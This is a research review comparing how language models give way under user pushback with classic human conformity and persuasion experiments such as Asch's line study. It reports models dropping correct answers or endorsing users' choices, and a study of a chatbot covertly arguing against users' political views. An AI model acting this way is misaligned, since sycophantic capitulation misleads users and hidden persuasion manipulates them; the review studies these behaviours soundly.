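*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) has a different mismatch. The persuader had to move a model from the correct option to a wrong one on factual questions, but only had to move it one step on matters of opinion, for example from support to neutral. A model that softened its opinion therefore counted as persuaded, while factual questions allowed no equivalent partial change.

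When studies used comparable measures for both kinds of question, models differed in which kind they were more easily persuaded on. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini resisted persuasion on 88.2% of hate-speech judgments and 84.0% of general facts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.2% and 45.3%. Yang and colleagues also found a wide spread between models on contested policy, where Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%. They attribute resistance on such questions to a guardrail, in this case training to stay neutral. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the type of question and did not examine how developers had trained the models.

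Huang and Zhang gave some of the same models moral stories, and arithmetic that required tracking two counters through many rounds of updates. They sampled each model's answers to find the questions on which it was torn. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash moved over 60 points more on moral stories that left them torn than on comparable arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to do the reverse. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, its answers changed more often than in the no-pressure control, by 68 to 75 points on arithmetic and 13.1 points on moral stories. But the 13.1 is an average over all the stories, most of which it answered decisively, while the researchers had set the arithmetic near the limit of each model's ability.

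Uncertainty made models easier to sway on moral questions too. Across ten models, the same message had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's 21 sampled answers were divided than on stories where they all agreed. A study can therefore find models firmer on facts simply because it chose easy facts and difficult dilemmas. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the topic of a factual question also matters. User opinions swayed models more on questions about people, the arts and sports than on other factual topics, and the tendency remained among questions of equal difficulty.

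### How the form of the answer changes the result

The rate also depends on how the researcher collects the second answer. Huang and Zhang had models reply freely and end with a verdict, answer yes or no, or pick a lettered option. When models replied freely, the correlation between their ranking under opposing views and their ranking under expressions of doubt was about zero. It rose to 0.65 with yes/no answers.

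Some of that agreement came from the question format. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, so a consistent model should answer "yes" to exactly one. Under pressure, many models became more likely to answer "no" to both. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shift toward "no" was as large as 26.4 points. When Huang and Zhang counted only the phrasing in which changing the verdict meant answering "yes", the correlation between the rankings was 0.34. Researchers who use only one phrasing may count this drift toward "no" as a change of mind, or miss real changes because of it.

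Huang and colleagues tried to measure a model's beliefs separately from its replies to the persuader. After each persuasive message, they asked a separate yes/no question and kept the answer out of the conversation. This is closer to a persuasion experiment on people, in which researchers collect the rating themselves. However, the results changed greatly when they also asked for a confidence score, a seemingly neutral addition. Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, while Mistral 7B's resistance on general facts rose from 8.9% to 45.2%.

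In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models spend up to ten rounds discussing moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. The researchers measured both switches between two positions and movement on a 0–100 scale. They scored the movement essentially as Moore and colleagues scored attitude shifts in people.

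| How the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 | Switched sides | Average movement on the scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factual information | 72.7% | 29.4 points |
| Appeals to values | 60.8% | 35.6 points |

Information was the more effective technique by the first measure, and appeals to values were more effective by the second. So a researcher can't use the flip rate to predict the attitude shift, even for the same model and topics.

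Geng and colleagues also found shifts when nobody was arguing with the model. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of 51 policy questions and GPT-5 to 13.5%. The shifts tended to follow the politics of the text, so they weren't random changes that appeared when the question was repeated. In a smaller test with conservative texts, blanking out the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic left Grok 4's shift rate at 90%, so arguments about the particular policy can't account for all of the effect. Some of the shift in a long persuasive conversation may likewise come from the accumulated text and not from pressure to agree.

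### Whether endorsing a personal choice is a change of attitude

Yang and colleagues' figure of 77.0% for personal choices may make models look more pliable than they are, because a user's preference is good evidence about which option will suit them. If a user asks whether to take a warm bath or a slow walk and keeps returning to the bath, a model can sensibly recommend the bath without changing its view of baths and walks in general. By contrast, a user's conviction that the capital of France is Lyon is almost no evidence about what the capital is.

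By the scoring rules, the models were doing more than being polite. A reply counted as an endorsement only if the model favored the user's option, for instance by telling them to go with it. Affirming the user's right to decide, or saying that either option could work, was not enough. Endorsement was harder to judge here than for facts, however, and human annotators agreed less about these replies than about any other kind.

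Yang and colleagues excluded conversations in which the model had already endorsed the user's option, but kept those in which it had taken no side. They therefore counted a model as yielding if it first called both options reasonable and then chose the bath, even though it had no position to abandon. On personal choices, at least 92% of each model's endorsements began right after the first push. We would expect this pattern if the user had supplied a missing preference, but also if the model simply tends to agree with users. None of the 13 conditions was a no-pressure control, so it is also unclear how often a model would have chosen the user's option if the user had just asked again.

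Courtesy doesn't fully explain why the models endorsed users' choices. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed near 90%. If agreeing were plainly the right response to a stated preference, more reasoning should not have lowered Sonnet 5's rate so sharply. Some of the choices also affected other people, such as whether to mute a draining friend for a week or talk to them directly. And in 53 of the 303 conversations in which a model offered crisis resources, it also endorsed the user's choice. Whether that was considerate or careless depends on what the user had chosen.

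One could test whether the model's attitude had changed by asking it afterwards what it would recommend to someone else in the same circumstances. If it now recommended baths to strangers too, that would suggest it had been persuaded and was not just being polite. Geng and colleagues came closer to such a test by giving models tasks in which their actions implied a position. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases and its actions in 40.0%, while GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% and its actions in 40.6%. What a model says at the end of a conversation therefore does not reliably predict what it will do next. Yang and colleagues recorded only what the model told the user, so their 77.0% is best compared with how often people support a friend's stated plan.

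## Persuasion experiments on people's opinions

Most recent persuasion experiments use the same design as Moore and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5. Participants rate a statement before and after a message or conversation that argues for one side, and researchers compare them with a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three large persuasion experiments in the UK, covering 707 political statements. They report 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 different individuals. Each participant answered three questions about a statement on a 0–100 scale and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but on average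 stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' second ratings, adjusted for their first ratings. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 62 while the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 points, because the persuaded group would have risen 2 points without any persuasion.

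Asking people for a rating beforehand makes the estimate more precise, but it might also discourage them from changing their rating, since they may want to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no such bias across six studies. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a re-examination with 13,163 US adults, found slightly but consistently smaller effects when participants had answered the same question earlier. Published attitude shifts may therefore be a little too small.

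### How researchers choose the questions

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, began with 60 debate questions that anyone could understand and argue from either side without preparation. This rule excluded the question of whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because debating it properly takes data and research. Twenty US crowd workers then rated each question for how far they agreed, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. Salvi and colleagues dropped the ten questions with the most one-sided answers and then the 20 rated hardest to debate. The remaining 30 questions ranged from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

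Settled questions also make persuasion hard to measure. If someone already rates a statement at 95 out of 100, an argument for it can add at most 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten statements partly because public support for them was moderate, so opinions could move in either direction. Other researchers look for issues on which people haven't made up their minds. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic picked emerging topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration, because it expected opinions on them to be easier to change.

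These choices make sense for comparing persuaders, but researchers who study capitulation choose questions in nearly the opposite way. They start from answers that a model got right, and some also screen out lucky guesses. Persuasion researchers tend to drop questions that almost everyone answers the same way, such as what the capital of France is. So the two literatures would find different amounts of movement even if people and models were equally firm.

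### How far people moved

In the 2025 experiments, conversations moved participants' ratings an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position. Among participants who initially disagreed with that position, the shift was 15.2 points. The overall average is lower because the models argued for their assigned position even with participants who already held it, and those participants' ratings had little room to move. The 15.2-point shift is the fairer comparison with models' capitulation rates, which cover only cases where the model starts out disagreeing with the user.

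Arguments and facts accounted for much of the change in people's opinions. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 9. Models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Participants apparently responded to what looked like evidence, which is informational influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

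In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of rating to compare AI with human persuaders. Participants didn't know which they were chatting with. Relative to a control chat on a neutral topic, ordinary crowd workers moved participants 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI models averaged about 14.

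The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of fact-checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" contains no fact-checkable claims.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute written debates, each arguing a randomly assigned side. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the person's age, education and politics. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these details ended up agreeing with their opponent's side more than people who debated another person, by 0.36 points on a 1–5 scale.

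The 0.36 figure measures the difference from the comparison group, not movement from the starting point. In the other three conditions, including debates between two people, participants tended to move away from their opponent and toward the side they had been told to argue. Part of the 0.36 therefore reflects this movement in the comparison group, and the experiment had no group that skipped the debate. It is unclear whether the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported that the difference between GPT-4 with and without them was not statistically significant after all (P = 0.07).

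All these participants agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 US registered voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of those participants had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it.

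The table puts the results on a common scale by counting each step of a five-point scale as 25 points.

| Study | Attempt at persuasion | Comparison group | Average shift | On a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversation with AI | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 of 100 | 9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation with AI | Chat on a neutral topic | About 14 of 100 | 14 |
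| Salvi and colleagues | Debate with GPT-4, given personal details | Debate with a person | 0.36 on a 1–5 scale | 9 |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | Chat on a neutral topic | 0.49 on a five-point scale | 12 |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert argument | Ordinary chatbot | 0.05 on a five-point scale | 1 |

The covert version had little effect partly because it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned. Even among people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated shift was only 0.09 points on the five-point scale, probably because a passing remark in a conversation about something else is a weak argument.

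The open-conversation figures therefore apply only to people who have already joined a conversation in which someone argues with them. Capitulation rates are limited in the same way, since they describe what a model does after a user objects but not how often users object.

### What an average shift hides

Velez and colleagues also treated one of their three questions, on support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a vote. They counted support as a vote in favor and a neutral or opposed answer as a vote against. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued, although the average rating on all three questions moved only about 12 points out of 100. The covert chatbot's effect on the vote was 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

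Even the vote total depends on how neutral answers are grouped. Here they were grouped with opposition, so a supporter who moved to neutral counted as a lost vote, while an opponent who moved to neutral counted as no change. Grouping neutral answers with support could have given a different total from the same answers.

The 2026 debater experiments come closer to measuring a flip rate. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. However, someone who starts at 48 out of 100 can cross the middle with a small shift, and some would cross it if they rated the statement again without any persuasion. The gap of 16.5 percentage points between AI and human persuaders is more informative than the 48%, because both groups included people near the middle.

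Large changes of opinion may also be rarer than an average suggests. In Anthropic's experiment, people read a single argument of about 250 words, and most either did not change their rating or moved one step on a seven-point scale. Movements in opposite directions also cancel out in an average, so a small average shift can hide people who moved further from the persuader's position.

Each person's two ratings show how much their opinion moved, but can't establish whether the argument moved it. The control group only shows how far the average would have moved without persuasion, not what any particular participant would have done. Models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can replay the same first answer with and without a challenge, which is impossible with a person. Two ratings also can't show when in the conversation someone's opinion moved, so finding that out would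 require recording their belief at each turn.

A rating given straight after a conversation also doesn't show whether the person will still hold the new view later. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments retained 36–42% of the initial shift. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people to rate the statements again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

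They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points could have disappeared because people forgot the arguments or heard better ones, but some of that initial change may have been participants being polite. Like the model that Dutta and colleagues asked again in a fresh conversation, people mostly went back toward their original answers, although they had far more time to forget.

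### Ratings and actions

People can also find advice convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which was binding if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing and the AI as more trustworthy, each by a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. But they chose to donate an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

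The study is a good reason not to use people's opinion of a message to measure how far it moved them. It is weaker evidence that people's attitudes differ from their behavior, because the ratings were about the adviser and not about giving to charity. The advisers also had no instructions to push donations up or down. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90, so participants who followed the advice exactly would have given about the same in both groups.

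An AI can persuade people to donate money, at least when the stakes are small. In the last of the 2026 debater experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI fundraiser raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

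The clearest evidence that attitudes and actions can diverge comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But a conversation's effect on attitudes was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second). Telling the AI to focus on facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures.

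Hackenburg and colleagues compared so few versions that they could have missed a moderate correlation. But another result makes the separation between attitudes and actions more believable: attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Many of those who signed had therefore changed what they did without changing their minds much.

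### Arguments against plain facts

These experiments measure how far arguments move people's opinions. Almost none of the questions has a right answer, so the experiments generally can't measure how often people abandon an answer they know to be right. The exception is Anthropic's control condition, in which participants read arguments by an older model, Claude 2, against indisputable claims, such as that water freezes at 0°C at normal pressure. Their average rating barely changed.

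An average change close to zero on these claims could still include a few people who gave in, so comparing it with the 1.3% of conversations in which Yang and colleagues' models conceded plain facts doesn't show that people and current models are about equally firm. The participants also read one argument and gave a rating, without anyone insisting that they were wrong. Anthropic included these claims to detect inattention and other noise, assuming that nobody would really change their mind about them. It would therefore have treated giving way as a flaw in the measurements, whereas researchers studying capitulation would want to count it.

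## Experiments that put people under social pressure about plain facts

Since the early 1950s, social psychologists have run experiments in which people hear others contradict something obvious without giving any reason. Anthropic's participants read an argument, whereas the people in these experiments do not, which makes the experiments the closest human counterpart of a bare challenge.

### Asch's lines

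Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked male college students to pick which of three lines was as long as a given line. They answered aloud in turn, in groups of usually about eight. Only one student in each group was a real participant, and he answered next to last. Asch had told the others to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The line they chose was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

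The 123 participants gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of those 12 rounds. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong 0.7% of the time. Hearing the majority's answers therefore caused nearly all the errors, and lucky guesses, which can inflate a model's capitulation rate, had little effect here.

Few participants behaved like the average. Twenty-nine never gave a wrong answer, while 35 gave one in at least eight of the 12 rounds. In all, 94 of the 123 (76%) gave way at least once. Tang and colleagues count giving way once as a collapse, so their method would put Asch's students at 76% rather than 36.8%.

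The pressure did not build up much over time. More than half of the students who gave way had done so by the second round in which the majority was wrong. In a longer version with 36 such rounds, 13 of 19 students gave way, but none did so for the first time after the eighth. The models that Tang and colleagues tested kept giving way as conversations got longer, but they faced a new argument each time, while Asch's majority only kept naming wrong lines.

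Asch interviewed the participants afterwards, and their answers show both of Deutsch and Gerard's kinds of influence. One student thought there was "a greater probability of eight being right", which is informational influence. Another said he had gone along mostly "because I wanted to agree with them", which is normative influence. Of the 54 students Asch asked directly, 70% said the others had made them doubt their own accuracy, and doubt was common even among those who didn't go along with the group.

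Asch also showed the lines again to students who had erred at least six times, and this time they judged them correctly. This resembles what Dutta and colleagues found when they asked a model again in a fresh conversation, although Asch had already told the students about the trick. The students' own accounts were less reliable, since some who had gone along with the group ten or twelve times remembered doing so once or twice.

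Stronger evidence about their motives comes from a version in which the majority spoke aloud but the participant wrote his answers down. The error rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 0.7% in the control group, which suggests that about two thirds of the original effect depended on having to disagree out loud. The estimate is rough because only 14 students took part. Their answers also weren't fully private, since all but one student assumed the experimenter would compare them with the majority's.

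Participants also made far fewer errors when one other person broke with the majority. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported that participants with a truthful partner in the group made only a quarter as many errors. When one accomplice instead chose a line that was further off than the majority's, the participants' error rate fell to 9%. That accomplice gave them no reason to think their own answer was correct, but they were no longer alone in disagreeing with the majority.

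### How typical the 36.8% is

Asch's well-known conformity rate comes from male American students in the early 1950s. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The experiments that followed Asch's 1956 procedure most strictly averaged 25%.

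Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It was higher in countries that valued the group more relative to the individual, and when the wrong line was closer in length to the right one. It was lower when the majority belonged to a group other than the participant's. Together, the features that Bond and Smith examined explained less than a fifth of the variation among the American studies, so much of the spread from 0% to 60% remains unexplained.

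One of their results seems to conflict with what Asch found when participants wrote their answers. Across the 133 experiments, it made no significant difference whether the majority would learn the participant's response. However, only 14 of the experiments kept the response from the majority, and these also differed from the rest in other ways. Asch's comparison is more direct because he changed little else between his two versions, but he had far fewer participants.

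The effect still appears in more recent experiments. In a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the error rate was 35%, and according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% of participants conformed at least once. The first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of people, as with Asch's 36.8% and 76%.

### Paying people to be right

Asch's students lost nothing by naming the wrong line. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) therefore repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and paid about half of them one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Each participant sat with five accomplices, who gave a wrong answer in six of ten rounds.

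Unpaid participants were wrong in 33% of those rounds and paid participants in 25%, so payment prevented an average of half an error per person over six rounds. Error rates varied much more between rounds, from 10% to 47% among unpaid participants. One franc is a small reward, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger one would remove the effect of social pressure.

Earlier experiments that paid people for correct answers seem to contradict each other. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, Baron and colleagues had 90 people identify figures they had seen, after two accomplices named the wrong one. When the task was easy, the chance of winning $20 cut errors by about half, to 15%. When it was hard, the same reward made people conform more. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and paying for accuracy made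 them choose it more often.

Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on the findings that payment increases conformity, but the results are compatible if payment simply makes people try harder to be right. People who can see the answer do best by trusting their own eyes, while those who can't are often better off following others, especially on a trivia question, where the popular answer may well be correct. Payment would then make people capitulate less when they know the answer and defer more when they don't, so a study that counts both as conformity could find an effect in either direction.

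It also matters whether the experimenter rewards group or individual accuracy. Deutsch and Gerard's participants conformed more when they could win a prize as a group, which gave them a reason to agree with the others. Franzen and Mader's participants earned the same one-franc reward regardless of what the others did.

### From lines to political opinions

After the line task, Franzen and Mader asked the same participants five yes-or-no political questions. The accomplices again all gave the same answer. For some participants, they said yes to the first question and no to the other four, and for the rest they gave the opposite answers.

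| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Said yes after the others said yes | Said yes after the others said no | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% | 23 points |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% | 43 points |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% | 38 points |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% | 48 points |
| Companies | 46% | 8% | 38 points |

The average gap is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38% and set beside the 33% for lines. These figures look like different things, since one is a difference between two groups of people and the other is an error rate. Under a simple assumption, though, they can be compared. Let *q* be the share of people who would say yes if they answered alone. Let *a* be the share of the others, who would say no, that a unanimous yes wins over, and let *b* be the share of the yes-sayers that a unanimous no wins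 over. If nobody moves away from the group, the gap is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

This is the average of the two rates at which people abandon their own answer, weighted by how many people hold each view. So the 38% applies to people who would otherwise have disagreed with the group. The 33% does too, because almost everyone would have rejected the wrong line.

On average, only about 19% of participants moved on each opinion question, because the 38-point gap adds together those who moved to yes in one condition and those who moved to no in the other. Many participants already agreed with what the accomplices said, so they had no opinion to give up. For the line questions, the corresponding figure is the full 33%.

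The similar rates also don't show that people hold opinions about as firmly as facts. As Franzen and Mader acknowledge, their questions were moderate and general, and participants may rarely have thought about them. Someone with no settled view on employers' associations gives up little by agreeing with the group, whereas a person looking at a line can see the answer. The political questions also always came second, after participants had spent ten rounds deciding whether to go along with the same five people.

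Franzen and Mader summarize an older study in which Crutchfield (1955) found a similar gap, even though participants didn't have to disagree with anyone publicly. Only 19% of people who judged alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who believed that others agreed. The participants answered anonymously, so embarrassment in front of the others can't easily explain the difference. The two groups were small, with 40 and 50 people.

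How much a dissenter helps others resist a majority depends on the kind of question. *Consensus and Conformity* (1969), by Vernon Allen and John Levine, asked participants what they saw, what they knew and what they thought. A later experiment, *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence*, tested 103 female students on visual items and opinions. A dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both. A dissenter whose answer was even further off than the majority's reduced it significantly only on visual items.

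On a visual item, any disagreement may be enough to suggest that the majority can be mistaken, but on an opinion item, a dissenter at the far end of the scale still leaves the participant with no one who shares their view. The data fit earlier results but cast doubt on how widely Allen and Levine's own explanation of dissent on visual items applies. A researcher comparing conformity on facts and opinions therefore has to consider who else is in the group as well as how the questions are worded.

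### One opponent, and being asked again

A user who disputes a model's answer is like a single opponent in Asch's experiments. Asch varied the number of opponents from one to 15, and almost all of the increase in conformity came from the first few.

| Number of opponents | Wrong answers |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Participants who faced a single opponent were wrong only about 3 percentage points more often than people who judged alone. Asch's 3.6% is therefore a much better human figure than his 36.8% for how often people give up a plain fact when one other person contradicts them.

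Asch's participants did not face pushback in the strict sense, because they heard the wrong answer before giving their own. People who have already answered aloud might be firmer, since they would have to take their answer back. Asch had the impression that students who settled on a line before the others spoke were more independent. Similarly, in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 12B was more likely to keep its earlier answer when it could see it.

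Forensic psychologists use a test that is closer to pushback. In the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, an interviewer reads out a short story and asks questions about it, many of which assume details that were not in the story. The interviewer then tells the person that they have made mistakes, whether or not they have, and asks the questions again. The "shift" score counts the answers that change, so it is similar to a model's flip rate and has the same drawback.

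However, the questions test memory of a story heard once, so many first answers will be uncertain. A high shift score may reflect a poor memory, a wish to satisfy the interviewer, or both. To estimate capitulation, a researcher would need the individual answers that were correct at first and a no-pressure control.

Even that control would not be entirely free of pressure, because asking a question again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Children sometimes change a correct answer for no other reason. In a classroom this is a sensible inference, since teachers tend to move on after a right answer and ask again after a wrong one. Let *p* be a child's confidence in the first answer, *r* the chance that an adult repeats the question after a right answer, and *w* the chance after a wrong one. Once the adult has repeated the question, the child's confidence should be

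*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*].

Suppose adults repeat a question after 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A child who was 70% sure of an answer should then be only about 37% sure when the question is repeated, and should consider another answer. A child who was 95% sure should still be about 83% sure and keep the first answer. When an experimenter repeats every question, the repetition is no evidence that the answer was wrong, but the child has no way of knowing that every question will be repeated.

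The same may apply to models, which learn from text written by people who mostly ask "Are you sure?" when they have doubts. This could explain some of the correct answers that Qwen2.5-7B lost in Tran's no-pressure control, but so could chance variation.

A person can also influence someone else's answer without meaning to challenge it. Gabbert and colleagues (2003) showed pairs of witnesses different films of the same event, so that each saw some details the other did not. After the two had talked, witnesses often reported details that only their partner had seen. One partner was enough to produce this effect, although one person had almost no effect in Asch's experiment, most likely because the witnesses could no longer check what the film had shown. A partner who mentions something you don't remember may have noticed more than you did, so the witnesses were mostly deferring about details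 they didn't know themselves.

### Models that read other participants' answers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted the group experiment to 12 open models. The prompt listed the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The model conformed if it gave that option but had answered differently on its own. In some prompts, the researchers also told the model whether the others belonged to its own group or another. The groups were AI and human, different families of models, or simply "Blue" and "Green".

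Soffer and colleagues compare their results with those of Abrams and colleagues (1990), who had varied group membership in people.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Models, answering at once | Models, reasoning first | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% | 6.7% | 32% |
| The model's or person's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% | 58% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% | 8% |

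Both models and people went along more with their own group, but the difference was much larger in people. When the models reasoned before answering, group labels no longer had a statistically significant effect on average. In models that answered immediately, the meaningless color labels had the strongest effect, cutting conformity to 4.2% when the majority belonged to the other color group.

The first row doesn't show that people conform more than twice as much as models, because the 13.3% is an average over nine tasks and only one is a version of Asch's lines, rewritten as text. The others include science exams and logic puzzles with up to seven objects, so models probably made some of their switches without knowing the right answer. That would make them look more likely to conform on plain facts than they are. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, also raises the average. It conformed 40.8%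 of the time, and the other 11 averaged about 10.8%.

Reasoning may have lowered conformity by helping models keep answers they could already give, or by helping them work out answers they would otherwise have taken from the group. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed less on tasks they could solve better, and that reasoning improved their ability to solve them. The second explanation therefore probably accounts for at least part of the drop in conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%.

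A single ally who gave the right answer did not reduce the models' conformity as it had for Asch's students. Conformity hardly changed when the ally came from the majority's own group, and it rose to 21.4% when the majority shared the model's group and the ally came from the other group. This result may depend on the group labels, because Zhu and colleagues found that a single dissenter made Llama 3 8B conform less even when the dissenter's answer was also wrong.

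Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each model filled a blank in a sentence such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". The researchers first asked each model 100 times to see which words it chose on its own. They then offered it four words and told it that up to ten others had all picked the same word, one it had chosen less often.

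The result depended strongly on which word the others had picked. If the model sometimes chose that word anyway, ten others choosing it raised its share of the model's answers by an average of 49 percentage points. If the model had never chosen the word but it meant nearly the same as the model's most frequent choice, the increase was 30 points. If the word had a clearly different meaning, there was no increase. By contrast, some of the students Asch tested still went along with the majority when the lines differed by seven inches.

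Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a shift toward a word the model had sometimes chosen is like informational influence, and that a shift toward a word it had never chosen is closer to normative influence. The second comparison is doubtful because a near-synonym can fill the blank well even if the model never chose it in 100 attempts, so the model need not have gone against its own judgment. A wish to fit in should also have moved the models at least slightly toward the clearly unsuitable words. All the shifts are easier to explain if the models treated other people's choices as evidence about which acceptable word fits best.

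The number of other participants also mattered. A single participant moved the models by 22 points toward a word they sometimes chose, and the effect leveled off between five and ten participants. Asch's results follow a similar pattern, except that a single opponent had almost no effect. The different questions could explain this, since one person's preference is useful when either word would do but nearly worthless when one line is plainly longer.

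### Seven typed answers and seven people

Asch's students had to contradict other people to their faces, and many worried about what those people would think of them. A model given a list of seven answers in a prompt would not be in that position, even if the questions were identical. When Asch had students write their answers down, most of the effect disappeared. The resulting 12.5% is close to the 13.3% for models, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the first figure comes from 14 students and the second from nine mixed tasks.

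The evidence that the others provide also differs. Suppose someone is 99% sure of one of two possible answers to a question. If one other person, who is right 70% of the time, chooses the other answer, Bayes' rule lowers that confidence only to about 98%. If seven such people choose it independently, confidence falls to about 21%, and switching is sensible. Seven honest opponents would be even stronger evidence on lines that almost everyone judges correctly. Asch's students were less foolish than they may appear, because they had no reason to suspect that the others were acting.

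This calculation holds only if the seven people judge independently. If six of them copy the first, they count as one, and confidence should stay at about 98%. Several of Asch's students suspected such copying. A model has more reason to suspect it, because all seven answers arrive in a single message that one person could have written. If the model conforms less than people do, it may be discounting the evidence correctly rather than resisting pressure better.

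A user who repeats a wrong answer three times is still one person, and the repetition adds no new observation. Asch's single opponent is the closest match in number, but he was a fellow student with no authority over the participant. The model is supposed to help the user, so its situation is more like that of a person whose interviewer tells them they have made mistakes.

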